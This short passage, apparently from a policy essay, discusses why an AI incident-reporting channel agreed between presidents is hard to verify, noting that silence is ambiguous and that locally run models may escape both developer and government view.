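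The incident-reporting channel is the only one of the three promises that the presidents have begun to adopt, but each side would find it the hardest to verify. If one side reports nothing, it may have had no incidents, failed to detect them, or decided not to disclose them. When people run models on their own computers, neither the developer nor the government may ever learn what happened.
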